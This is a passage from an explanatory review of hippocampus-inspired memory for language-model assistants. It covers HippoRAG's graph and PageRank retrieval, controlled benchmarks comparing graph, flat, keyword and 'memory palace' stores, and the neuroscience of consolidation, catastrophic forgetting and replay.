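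When all links run both ways and count equally, a node's PageRank is its value multiplied by its number of links and divided by the starting node's number of links. B has two links and A has one, which accounts for the factor of two. In a search, PageRank therefore gives extra weight to phrases with many links, such as the name of a country, while the value function would not.

Millidge hypothesizes that the hippocampus computes this table for any graph that other regions supply, which would explain why one structure handles both navigation and memory. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* describes a network of interconnected cells that computes the table when its connection strengths match the transition probabilities. Activity fades at each step as it passes from cell to cell, and it adds up to the same sum. CA3 is an obvious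 candidate for this network because it has many internal connections.

But Millidge concedes that nobody has worked out how the known circuit would do it. He also says it is unclear whether hippocampal recall is as elaborate as PageRank or closer to the single lookup of a Hopfield network. The second question matters more for HippoRAG, because the evidence for pattern completion supports recovering one stored memory, not walking through several.

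### How HippoRAG finds a professor

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues use the question "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" The answer is Thomas Südhof. Thousands of passages may mention Stanford professors or Alzheimer's research, and no single passage needs to mention both. HippoRAG prepares the archive in advance:

1. A language model reads each passage and lists the named things in it, then writes short statements in three parts, called triples, such as (Thomas Südhof, works at, Stanford).
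2. Each phrase becomes a node in a graph, and each triple becomes a link between two nodes.
3. An embedding model compares the phrases with one another and links those with a similarity above 0.8, so that two spellings of a name end up joined.
4. The program records how many times each phrase occurs in each passage.

When a question arrives, the search takes four more steps:

5. The language model picks out the named things in the question, here "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's".
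6. The embedding model finds the closest node for each. These are the query nodes.
7. Personalized PageRank starts from the query nodes, with an even chance at each step of restarting or continuing.
8. Each passage's score is the sum of the scores of its phrases, counting repeats, and the highest-scoring passages go to the language model.

An example with four passages shows why this works. One passage states that Südhof works at Stanford, and another that he studies Alzheimer's. A third places a different professor at Stanford, and a fourth is about an Alzheimer's researcher somewhere else. Before the walk, all the weight is split evenly between the two query nodes, "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's". Each passage contains exactly one of them, so the four passages tie. After the walk, the query nodes have 1/3 each, Südhof has 1/6 because he is connected to both, and the other two people have 1/12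 each. Südhof's two passages therefore score 1/2 each, and the others score 5/12 each.

HippoRAG also divides each query node's starting weight by the number of passages that mention it, an adjustment called node specificity. If ten passages mention Stanford and fifty mention Alzheimer's, Stanford starts with five times the weight. Search engines have long given rare words more weight similarly, but they use a count over the whole collection. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues prefer their version because the brain could compute it locally, without a neuron connected to every memory.

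The office assistant's question shows a limit of the method. The phrases in the three notes form a chain from "Friday" to "Priya" to "Lisbon office" to "August" (leaving out the month of the move). Priya is the only name in the question, so the walk starts there. The notes about the move, the holiday and the closure score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.22, so the closure note, which holds the answer, still ranks third. But in an archive of three million notes, it would rank above every note with no link to Priya, which is a large improvement on plain retrieval.

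The note with the closing date would not rank above the notes that mention Priya. The restarts keep at least half of the total weight on "Priya", so any note containing her name ranks above any note without it, as long as each phrase occurs once per note. If a hundred notes mention Priya, the note with the closing date ranks 101st at best. The words "office" and "closed" could have narrowed the search, but HippoRAG discards them in step 5.

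### What the first version achieved

In 2024, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on three sets of questions that require facts from more than one passage, using 1,000 questions from each. They searched 6,119 to 11,656 passages per set and measured recall@5, here the average share of a question's needed passages that appeared among the first five results. They mainly compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, a strong embedding-based search method of the time. They also tested versions of HippoRAG with parts removed or replaced.

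| Recall@5 (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Query nodes only, no PageRank | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Query nodes and their neighbours, no PageRank | 38.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| No node specificity | 50.2 | 88.8 | 73.7 |
| No synonym links | 50.2 | 85.6 | 75.7 |

HippoRAG gained about 21 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, gained a little on MuSiQue and lost a little on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it retrieved every needed passage in its top five results for 75.7% of questions, compared with 37.1% for ColBERTv2. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues say this dataset suits their method because it centres on named entities. They consider HotpotQA a weak test of combining facts because its wrong passages are easy to tell from the right ones.

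Without PageRank, this version of HippoRAG was worse than ColBERTv2 on all three datasets, because reducing passages to phrases discards most of their content. Adding PageRank made up for that loss, raising scores by 28 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 11 on each of the others. Spreading a little weight to direct neighbours was a poor substitute for PageRank. Synonym links and node specificity each added at most four points.

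A language model can also follow a chain of facts by alternating between searching and reasoning, as IRCoT does. With ColBERTv2 as its search tool, IRCoT beat HippoRAG on MuSiQue (53.7) and HotpotQA (82.0) but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA (74.4). It did best with HippoRAG as its search tool, scoring 57.6 on MuSiQue, 83.0 on HotpotQA and 93.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A single HippoRAG search was 10 to 30 times cheaper than IRCoT and 6 to 13 times faster. However, preparing 10,000 passages for HippoRAG cost about $15 and took an hour with GPT-3.5, the language model used in the main tests.

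Repeated searching is supposed to struggle with the Stanford question because there is no single path to follow from Stanford or from Alzheimer's. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of four questions that the researchers wrote by hand, starting from the answer. HippoRAG ranked the right passage among its first four results every time, while the other two methods missed it every time.

Of 100 errors analyzed on MuSiQue, 48 came from the step that extracts names from the question. For example, from "When was one internet browser's version of Windows 8 made accessible?" the model extracted only "Windows 8". Another 28 came from missing or wrong triples, and in the other 24 the graph walk failed although the names and triples were right.

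### HippoRAG 2

By 2025, plain retrieval had improved so much that it mostly outperformed the first HippoRAG. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (*From RAG to Memory*, 2025) rebuilt the system and reran the old one with a newer language model, Llama 3.3, and a much larger embedding model, NV-Embed-v2. They also tested on NaturalQuestions and PopQA, two sets of simple questions that mostly need one passage each.

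| Recall@5 (%) | NaturalQuestions | PopQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 alone | 75.4 | 51.0 | 69.7 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| HippoRAG, rerun | 44.4 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 90.4 | 77.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 78.0 | 51.7 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 |

The better embedding models barely improved the first version of HippoRAG, whose MuSiQue score rose from 51.9 to 53.2. It used them only to match names, and their much greater skill at comparing whole passages was of little use for that.

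HippoRAG 2 makes three main changes. It adds each passage to the graph as a node linked to all the phrases in it. It compares the whole question with the triples instead of extracting names from the question. It then uses a language model to discard triples that look irrelevant. The walk starts from the phrases in the remaining triples and from every passage, with each passage weighted by its similarity to the question times 0.05. If no triples remain, the system returns the plain retrieval results.

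This should improve the office assistant's retrieval. A question about when Priya's office is closed may well match the triple (Priya, moved to, Lisbon office). The walk would then start from "Lisbon office" as well as "Priya", and the note about August would be one step from a starting point.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the changes by undoing them. Going back to name matching lowered recall@5 from 74.7 to 53.8 on MuSiQue and from 96.3 to 78.8 on HotpotQA. Removing the passage nodes lowered it to 63.7 and 88.9, and removing the filter lowered it by only 1.7 and 0.9 points. Undoing the changes made little difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where name matching did slightly better than the method that replaced it.

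HippoRAG 2 was not tested without PageRank. Its lead over NV-Embed-v2, 5 points on MuSiQue and under 2 on HotpotQA, could come from matching triples, from the walk or from both. Testing it with the same starting weights but no walk would settle this. The error analysis gives some reason to doubt that the walk helps. In half of 100 imperfect results, at least half of the starting phrases occurred in the needed passages, but the graph search still did not rank all of those passages in the top five.

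Answers improved less than search results did. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, rose from 57.0 with NV-Embed-v2 to 59.8. The largest gain was 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the score for questions about whole novels hardly changed. The designers ran these comparisons themselves, using models from 2024 and 2025, so the independent comparisons described later are a better guide to whether graphs are worth the extra work.

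### Do the brain labels fit?

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give each part of HippoRAG the name of a brain region, and some of the names fit better than others.

In HippoRAG, the language model plays the role of the neocortex. Like the cortex, it turns raw input into usable features before the hippocampus stores anything. But in the indexing theory, the cortex also holds the content of memories, and recall means reactivating it. HippoRAG keeps that content as ordinary text in a file, outside the language model's weights, so the model could be replaced without losing any memories.

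HippoRAG's embedding model corresponds to the "parahippocampal region", the strip of cortex around the hippocampus that includes the entorhinal cortex. The comparison is based on position, since both sit between the cortex and the index. Their computations have little in common, because the embedding model only finds phrases with similar meanings and HippoRAG has nothing like grid cells.

The graph, or "hippocampal index", is the part of HippoRAG that best matches the hippocampus. Its phrases point to passages rather than containing them, and adding a passage changes the index without retraining the language model. The match is weaker for pattern separation. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues say storing separate phrases gives finer separation than storing embeddings, but a phrase such as "Alzheimer's" is one node however many passages mention it, and synonym links reduce the separation further.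 The walk works because passages share nodes. This sharing is close to how human concept cells behave and nearly the opposite of the chickadees' barcodes.

HippoRAG uses PageRank as its analogue of pattern completion in CA3. Both pass activity repeatedly through a web of links, starting from a partial cue. However, a Hopfield network settles on one stored pattern and suppresses the rest, whereas PageRank gives every node a score and can favour Südhof even though no stored passage contains the whole combination. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues cite work in cognitive science that found a correlation between the words people recall and PageRank scores. This gives some support to the comparison as a description of human recall, but it doesn't show what CA3 does.

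HippoRAG 2 borrows the psychological term "recognition memory" for its filter, but the filter judges whether a statement is relevant to a question, not whether it has been seen before. It describes its passage nodes as "dense coding", in which many neurons represent an item together, as opposed to "sparse coding" by a few. These nodes keep the full text alongside the phrases, which a search engineer might do without the brain analogy.

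### Where the gain came from

Engineers could have built either HippoRAG system without knowing about the hippocampus. The largest gain in the first version came from PageRank, a web search algorithm that was then about 25 years old. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did not derive it from the successor representation. A year and a half after HippoRAG's release, Millidge pointed out that the two share a matrix, so the link came after the design, as it did with attention and the Hopfield network. In HippoRAG 2, the largest measured gains came from two ordinary improvements to search, using more of the question's wording and keeping whole passages in the graph.

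The indexing theory may still have helped the researchers think of HippoRAG, since it suggests keeping a separate, easily updated index of associations. They combined this idea with existing tools, and the resulting system beat the search methods of 2024 on one kind of question. Even if the theory did help them, that isn't evidence that HippoRAG works like a brain.

The successor representation is a better argument for a real likeness, but differences remain even if the hippocampus does store *M*. An animal's transition table records how often it has moved from one place to another, so its habits shape the predictions. HippoRAG's links record which phrases a language model found together in a sentence or an embedding model judged similar, not how often anything has moved between them. HippoRAG also uses PageRank's weighting, which favours phrases with many links, and node specificity corrects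 for this only at the query nodes.

HippoRAG is like a map in that it uses the links between items to find others, but it is not a map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense because it has no distances or directions. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* separates a cognitive graph, made of nodes and links, from a cognitive map, which has the geometry of ordinary space. It argues that a successor representation could capture the layout of a living room by recording which steps tend to follow which, without storing anything spatial. An archive of notes doesn't need spatial geometry, since there is no true distance between Priya and August.

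The absence of movement is a more serious limitation. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine can infer that someone is a niece because it treats each type of link differently. HippoRAG labels each link it takes from a triple, but PageRank doesn't use the labels, so the walk treats "born in" and "is a citizen of" alike. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues name this as something to improve. When asked which district the Portuguese footballer Alhandra was born in, HippoRAG correctly ranked his page first and his birthplace second, but it ranked East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, fifth.

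## Tests of graph and spatial memory against plain text search

Designers of memory systems tend to run their own comparisons, as HippoRAG's did. But a new system usually differs from its rivals in several ways, such as its embedding model, the language model that writes the answers, or the amount of text that model receives. Chen, Liang and Xie (2026) complain in *TAGGRAPH* that such comparisons don't show which difference produced the gain. Since 2025, several groups have held most of a system fixed and changed only its structure. Their results are less favorable to graphs than the designers' own.

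### Finding a passage and answering a question

Most of these tests use one of three kinds of question set. Multi-hop sets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require facts from more than one encyclopaedia passage. LoCoMo consists of ten long conversations and 1,986 questions about them. Some questions can be answered from one remark, some require several, and others depend on dates or are designed to mislead the system. LongMemEval tests a chat assistant's memory of its user with 500 questions. In its smaller version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with 40 to 50 past sessions, only one or a few of which are relevant.

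Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* that multi-hop question sets barely test reasoning. A typical question asks who founded the company Kjaer Weis and in which city that person was born, which only requires looking up two facts in turn. Explaining why a company failed in a particular market would require combining financial reports, consumer trends and changes in regulation. Advocates of graphs expect the biggest gains on questions of this second kind, which these sets don't include.

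A system can also find the evidence and still answer wrongly. The memory program MemPalace put a relevant session among its first five results for 96.6% of LongMemEval questions, but only about 67% of its final answers were right, according to Dey and Viradecha's *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026). Part of the gap arises because this version of recall@5 counts a search as successful if at least one relevant session is among the five results, even when the question needs several. The language model can also misread what it receives.

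Answer scores can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (Shumao Sun, 2026) gives an example from LoCoMo, which scores answers by word overlap (F1). Asked how long Mel and her husband had been married, one version of Sun's system missed the relevant remark and gave a long, wrong answer that scored 0.429. Another version found the remark and correctly answered "5 years", but scored 0.364.

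### Graphs over documents

Xiang and colleagues built a benchmark intended to test graphs fairly. It uses medical guidelines, which contain many connected facts, and novels from before the twentieth century. The four types of task are finding a fact, reasoning across passages, summarising, and creative writing based on the text. They compared seven graph systems with plain retrieval, which used a second model to reorder its results. The accuracy score combines similarity in meaning and factual agreement with a reference answer.

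| Answer accuracy (%) | Plain retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Novels: reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Novels: summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Novels: creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Medical: facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Medical: reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Medical: summaries | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Medical: creative writing | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

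Plain retrieval and HippoRAG 2 were about equally good at finding facts. HippoRAG 2 led by 10 to 13 points on the other tasks about novels. Its lead was smaller on medical reasoning, and it did worse than plain retrieval on medical summaries. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which groups linked items into communities and has a language model summarise each one, did well on reasoning and summaries for novels but worse than plain retrieval on every medical task. Adding a graph therefore does not always improve on plain retrieval.

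The benchmark may also favour graphs. Its builders converted the texts into networks of entities and relations and then generated questions from pieces of those networks, which gives an advantage to any system that builds a similar network.

What each system retrieved explains some of these differences. For reasoning questions about novels, the first HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the needed evidence, against 64.5% for plain retrieval. But it also retrieved much more text that did not resemble the question, and its answers scored lower, at 38.5% against 42.9%. HippoRAG 2 retrieved less of the evidence than the first version (69.8%), but its results were closer to the question and it gave the best answers of any system.

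*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern on the same benchmark. Graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG raised evidence recall moderately, but their context relevance was between 36.86% and 54.61%, compared with 62.87% for plain retrieval. The two papers share three authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

Context relevance is slightly unfair to graph methods because it scores how similar in meaning the retrieved text is to the question, which is also how plain retrieval selects text. In the office assistant's archive, the note about the August closure answers the question about Priya but resembles it least, so retrieving it would lower the score. A low score can therefore mean either that a graph retrieved irrelevant text or that it found useful text that doesn't resemble the question. The first HippoRAG's poor answers about novels suggest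 that much of its extra text was irrelevant.

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the noise to the extraction of triples. A language model may read that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, yet extract a triple in which he did. The model also reads each passage separately, so nothing reconciles contradictory links. Some sentences don't fit the format. For example, no single triple can record both that Rachel agreed to go running with Phoebe and that she was reluctant.

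Extraction also takes a lot of time and tokens. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG 2 took 19 minutes to build its graph and sent about 5 million tokens to a language model, while LightRAG took 82 minutes and sent 35.5 million. Once the graph exists, HippoRAG 2 uses short prompts. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, its average prompt for the novels was 1,008 tokens, compared with 879 for plain retrieval and 7,208 for the first HippoRAG.

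Zhuang and colleagues responded by dropping the relations from the graph. Their system, LinearRAG, uses a small conventional program to find names and links each name to the sentences and passages that contain it. The relations stay in the original sentences, where the answering model can read them. Building this graph took about four minutes and used no language-model tokens. The approach makes sense because HippoRAG's walk ignores the labels on relations anyway.

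| Correct answers, judged by a language model (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, five passages | 58.6 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 61.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 60.8 |
| LinearRAG | 66.5 | 63.7 | 37.0 | 63.7 |

Removing the PageRank step from LinearRAG lowered its accuracy, which is direct evidence that a graph walk can help with multi-hop questions. All the systems in this comparison used the same embedding model, which is much smaller than the one in HippoRAG 2's own tests. A stronger model might narrow the gap.

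### Graphs over conversations

*Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared flat and graph stores on LongMemEval, whose chat histories are closer to a personal assistant's archive than an encyclopaedia is. Both stores used the same models. The flat store indexed a summary, facts and keywords extracted from each session. The graph had a node for each person or thing, with a description that was updated as sessions revealed more about it. When the answering model (GPT-4o) received whole sessions, the graph raised recall@5 from 92.8% to 96.9% and correct answers from 76.0% to 89.2%. On LongMemEval-M, which has longer histories, correct answers rose from 63.8% to 75.4%.

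This is the strongest controlled result in favour of graphs, but the winning system never followed a link. It matched the question to descriptions of people and things, then returned the sessions in which they appeared. Adding each node's neighbours to the search made almost no difference. Another graph, which linked similar notes, did worse than the flat store. Collecting everything about one person in one place helped, which is more like using a card index than a map. In a test with smaller models, a flat store matched the graph's recall (93.8% against 93.3%) once its search keys included the raw text of the sessions.

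The graph lost its advantage when the answering model received only the extracted descriptions. The model then answered 69.0% of questions correctly with the graph and 75.2% with the flat store, whose extracts held more information.

Sun's test on LoCoMo kept even more constant, including the stored text, the embeddings and the answering model. The graph linked each remark to the names in it and to the remarks just before and after. With the graph, recall among the first 25 results rose from 79.7% to 84.5%, but F1 for the answers rose only from 42.1 to 42.6, which could easily be chance. The answering model was GPT-3.5, and a newer model might have made better use of the extra evidence.

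Designers of graph memories reply that flat stores lack abilities that matter over months of use. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, say that flat stores lack links between notes and that many structured systems overwrite old facts. If a user who preferred Italian food now prefers Japanese, their system keeps both statements and records when each was true. They report an average improvement of 22.72% over other methods. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *H-MEM*, combine a graph with a tree of summaries that cover increasingly long periods, and report the best results on three benchmarks.

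Keeping dated versions of a fact is a good idea, though a flat store could hold the dates too. The reported gains are hard to interpret because each system differs in many ways from those it is compared with. They also depend on which systems are chosen for comparison. *G-Long* (2026) describes a graph memory with a recall@3 of 63% on LongMemEval, against 45% for the better of two older memory systems. The comparison did not include plain search.

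### Keyword search and long context

Chen and colleagues tested whether searching a graph works better than plain keyword search over the same notes. Their keyword method, BM25, ranks texts by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. To build the graph, a language model labelled each note with who, what, when, where and why. One graph search explored a few steps out from the matching labels, and another ran personalized PageRank. They also tested OpenClaw, an existing assistant that searches the raw conversations with both embeddings and keywords.

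The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, where a question scores 1 if the first relevant note is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. ATANT is a set of short, continuing stories about people's lives.

| Search method | LongMemEval-S | ATANT, core stories | ATANT, stress rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, a few steps (best version) | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.824 |
| Graph, PageRank | 0.844 | 0.554 | 0.826 |
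| Keywords only | 0.867 | 0.640 | 0.868 |
| Raw text, embeddings and keywords | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.847 |

On LongMemEval-S, switching off the PageRank walk lowered the score by only 0.020 when the search also started from notes that shared words with the question. Without those starting points, PageRank raised the score by 0.577. HippoRAG 2 also starts its walk from passages that resemble the question, so its PageRank step may add less than its designers suppose. On the core ATANT stories, removing the walk raised the score by 0.158, and Chen and colleagues could not establish why. These stories average fewer than eight notes each, so a language model could read them all.

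The labels were a weak point. Of 658 relevant notes that at least one graph search missed, 651 had no useful label from at least one of the three labelling models. One question was about a restaurant the assistant had recommended, but the labelling models had left out the recommendation because their instructions excluded facts that came only from the assistant.

Keyword search doesn't always do well either. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a system with keyword search answered 16.7% of LongMemEval questions correctly, however many results it passed on. With embedding search, accuracy rose from 35.0% with five results to 51.7% with forty. Chen and colleagues measured ranking rather than answer accuracy, but the contrast with their results suggests that details of the setup can matter as much as the choice between keyword and embedding search.

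The simplest alternative is to put the whole history in the context window. A LongMemEval-S history has about 250 exchanges, which fill only part of a million-token window. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found no overall winner. For questions about time, reading the raw history beat most of the memory systems. The researchers think merging and summarising notes destroys clues about the order of events.

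Graph systems handled changed facts most reliably in these tests, while systems that only add notes tended to return outdated notes. The most structured systems took orders of magnitude longer to build and search than simple stores, often without a matching gain in accuracy.

### MemPalace and its labelled rooms

These graphs are not spatial, but MemPalace takes its layout from the method of loci. The actress Milla Jovovich released it in April 2026, and it gathered more than 47,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in two weeks. Each wing stands for a person or project, each room stands for a topic, and each drawer holds a piece of the original text. A freelance designer might have a wing for a bakery client, with rooms for packaging and the website.

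Dey and Viradecha read the code and found that every drawer sits in one flat database, with its wing and room stored as labels. The drawers have no spatial positions and no routes between them. A search embeds the question and returns the drawers with the closest embeddings, and it can be limited to drawers with a particular label.

The 96.6% recall on LongMemEval came from this ordinary embedding search over verbatim text. Anyone can reproduce it with the same database and its default embedding model, without wings or rooms. Recall fell to 89.4% when MemPalace used rooms to adjust the ranking, and to 84.2% when it compressed the text into its own shorthand.

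Dey and Viradecha think MemPalace's best idea is to store everything word for word, because no one can know when a memory is stored which details a later question will need. They admit the advantage has narrowed. Mem0, a rival system that extracts facts, raised its LongMemEval score from about 49% to 93.4% in April 2026.

MemPalace's developers also claimed that the palace structure improved retrieval by 34%. That gain came from filtering, which most vector databases offer. Filtering helps when someone already knows where to look. Suppose the office assistant had one wing for each office and another for staff. A search limited to the Lisbon wing would skip the note about Priya's holiday and, in a large archive, almost everything else. But the user asked about Priya's office and may not know that it is in Lisbon. If the program guessed the staff wing from Priya's name, it would exclude the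 note with the answer. Wrong guesses like this may explain why using rooms lowered the LongMemEval score.

After an outside audit, the developers withdrew this claim and others, including a perfect score on LoCoMo. They had reached that score by retrieving 50 items per question, effectively the whole conversation.

WPP's *Inside the MemPalace* describes an independent test on questions from HotpotQA. With default settings, MemPalace found the correct sentences in its top five results 83.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a plain search with a standard embedding model. The article concludes that the 96.6% figure did not hold up, but that conclusion is too strong because the two tests used different questions and measures. Encyclopaedia passages also don't divide naturally into clients and projects. But the result agrees with Dey and Viradecha's finding that the palace adds nothing to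 the search.

The labels may still help the people who use the program. Dey and Viradecha suggest that someone who thinks of an archive as wings and rooms will find it easier to phrase searches and keep the archive in order. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with users. MemPalace retrieves items by their embeddings, and its labels can only rule out candidates, whereas in the method of loci a familiar place is the cue that brings back the item.

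### Structure that the model builds for itself

Graphs and palaces impose the same structure on everything. An alternative is to let the language model organise its own notes to suit the task. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, test this with a benchmark named StructMemEval. Its problems are easy for someone with well-organised notes and nearly impossible without them:

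- In the tree problems, messages mention family or company relations one at a time. If A is B's stepdaughter and C is B's wife, the system has to work out that C is A's parent.
- In the state-tracking problems, a user moves to a new city, makes friends with the neighbours, and perhaps moves back. The system has to say who the user's neighbours are now.
- In the counting problems, several people pay for one another over hundreds of messages, and the system has to work out who owes what.
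- In the recommendation problems, the system has to judge a user's tastes from scattered remarks about films, books and music.

Shutova and colleagues compared several memory systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain retrieval gave the model the ten closest messages. Mem0 stored extracted facts, with or without a graph. Mem-agent let the model write and edit its own text files as messages arrived. File memory works differently in *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about building designs, where an agent updates a single file after each session and the whole file goes into the next prompt.

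| Accuracy on the longest problems (%) | State tracking | Trees | Counting | Recommendation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Text files (Mem-agent) | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

Plain retrieval solved small problems reliably and at first did better than the memory agents. It failed once its results could no longer include all the necessary messages. Doubling the results to twenty did not help much. Similarly, *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* reports that retrieving forty items instead of five made no difference on its own questions about changing situations.

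Mem0 did no better with a graph database, even on family trees, while ordinary text files reached 98%. Unlike the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which has to learn the rules of kinship from many example families, a language model has already learned what words like "stepdaughter" mean and mainly needs somewhere to record how the family members are related.

But models often failed to organise their notes unless someone told them how. In trials with a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent would record that A was B's mother but not that B was A's daughter, and later could not find the link when starting from B. When a user moved house, it updated the user's file but left the old neighbours marked as neighbours. A short hint about how to arrange the notes made more difference than the choice between Mem0 and Mem-agent. Without hints, newer models were not always better. With the same file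 memory, GPT-5.5 averaged 35% and Claude Opus 4.7 27%.

Hints did not solve the counting problems. The usual mistake was a missing, duplicated or invented entry, such as a 15-euro sandwich that nobody had mentioned. A single bad entry usually makes the final balance wrong, so an error rate that would be harmless in a chat is too high for a ledger.

Plain retrieval's scores of zero are partly due to Shutova and colleagues choosing problems that it could not solve. The main comparisons also omit a model that reads the whole history at once. This would be a practical alternative, since the longest problems have only about 500 messages.

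### Which tasks repay the cost

For looking up a stated fact, these tests give little reason to use a graph or a memory palace, because searching the original wording is usually about as accurate and much cheaper. *Leto* (2026) reports mixed results. Its memory system answered 71.82% of LoCoMo questions correctly, 2.79 points below plain retrieval, but beat plain retrieval by 6.80 points on LongMemEval. The paper suggests that when a question names what to look for, plain search already works, so organising the notes adds less.

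A graph is more likely to be worth building for questions that combine scattered parts of long documents, as in the tests on novels. The case is strongest for HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG, which are cheaper designs that keep whole passages. Some evidence also supports graph systems when facts keep changing. A model that keeps its own files has done far better than search at tracking family relations and other situations over time, although long context might do as well when the history is short. Totals are best calculated by a program.

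*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design meeting for a project that had already chosen both a vector database and a knowledge graph before anyone had asked the system a question. It recommends adding embeddings when users keep wording things differently from the notes, and a graph when they keep asking questions that follow relations from one item to the next. The question about Priya's office is relational. If such questions are rare, though, an occasional second search, here for "Lisbon office", takes less work than building a graph of the whole archive.

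## Replay, consolidation and the division between fast and slow learning

All the stores in those comparisons, flat or graph, leave the language model unchanged. The office assistant can file a thousand notes about closures without its weights changing. Brains seem to go further, letting experiences they capture quickly change a slower kind of memory over time. Neuroscientists call this gradual process of stabilising and reorganising memories consolidation. The usual explanation of why brains need it starts from a weakness of neural networks.

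### How learning one fact can erase another

Suppose a tiny network has to learn which offices close in early August. Its first input is 1 for any office and its second is 1 only for Lisbon, so Lisbon is (1, 1) and Oslo is (1, 0). The output should be +1 for an office that closes and −1 for one that stays open. After each example, with input *x* and correct output *y*, the network changes its weights *w* by just enough to get that example right:

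$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{y-w\cdot x}{x\cdot x}\,x$$

The weights start at zero.

| Example | Weights afterwards | Output for Lisbon | Output for Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon closes | (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | +0.5 |
| Oslo stays open | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 |
| Lisbon again | (−0.25, 1.25) | +1 | −0.25 |
| Oslo again | (−1, 1.25) | +0.25 | −1 |
| Many more turns of each | (−1, 2) | +1 | −1 |

Learning about Oslo made the network wrong about Lisbon because both facts use the first weight, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Alternating between the two examples prevents this, and the final weights amount to a rule that offices stay open unless they are in Lisbon. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise. After the first example, the network already predicted that Oslo closes, although that prediction was wrong here.

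Smaller steps limit the damage. If the network had corrected only a tenth of its error on Oslo, its output for Lisbon would have slipped only from 1 to 0.85, but its output for Oslo would have been 0.35, which is still wrong. A slow learner has to be trained on Oslo many times, mixed with Lisbon, but most events in an animal's life happen once.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain solves this problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores an experience at once and later reinstates it in the neocortex. Each reinstatement changes the cortical connections only a little and is interleaved with reinstatements of other experiences, so the cortex can find structure that many experiences share. Old memories come to depend on the accumulated changes in the cortex, which would explain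 why H.M. lost memories from the years before his operation but kept his early ones. However, rats with hippocampal damage lose old and new memories alike in the water pool.

The hippocampus can learn quickly without overwriting old memories because pattern separation keeps its codes distinct. Vector-HaSH avoids overwriting in a similar way, which is how it learned eleven simulated rooms without rehearsal. But a system that keeps all its memories separate can't learn what the rooms have in common, so the theory also requires a slow learning system and a process that supplies it with memories.

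### Replay in sleep and rest

Replay is the reactivation, during rest or sleep, of neural sequences from an earlier experience, and it is the main candidate mechanism for consolidation. It also shows the link between navigation and memory most clearly, because the reactivated sequences represent a path through a place and appear to affect later memory.

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded 50 to 100 CA1 cells at once in each of three rats, first during about 20 minutes of sleep, then while the rat foraged, then during sleep again. The 302 pairs of cells with overlapping place fields fired together more in the second sleep period than in the first, while about 2,100 pairs with separate fields showed no such increase. The baseline from the first sleep period matters because cells that already had strong links would have fired together in both.

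The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, estimated from three points per rat. It was strongest during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity that Tingley and Buzsáki's group later linked to glucose. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that random noise occasionally tips a heavily interconnected network, such as CA3, into one of its stored patterns, which would be pattern completion with almost no cue.

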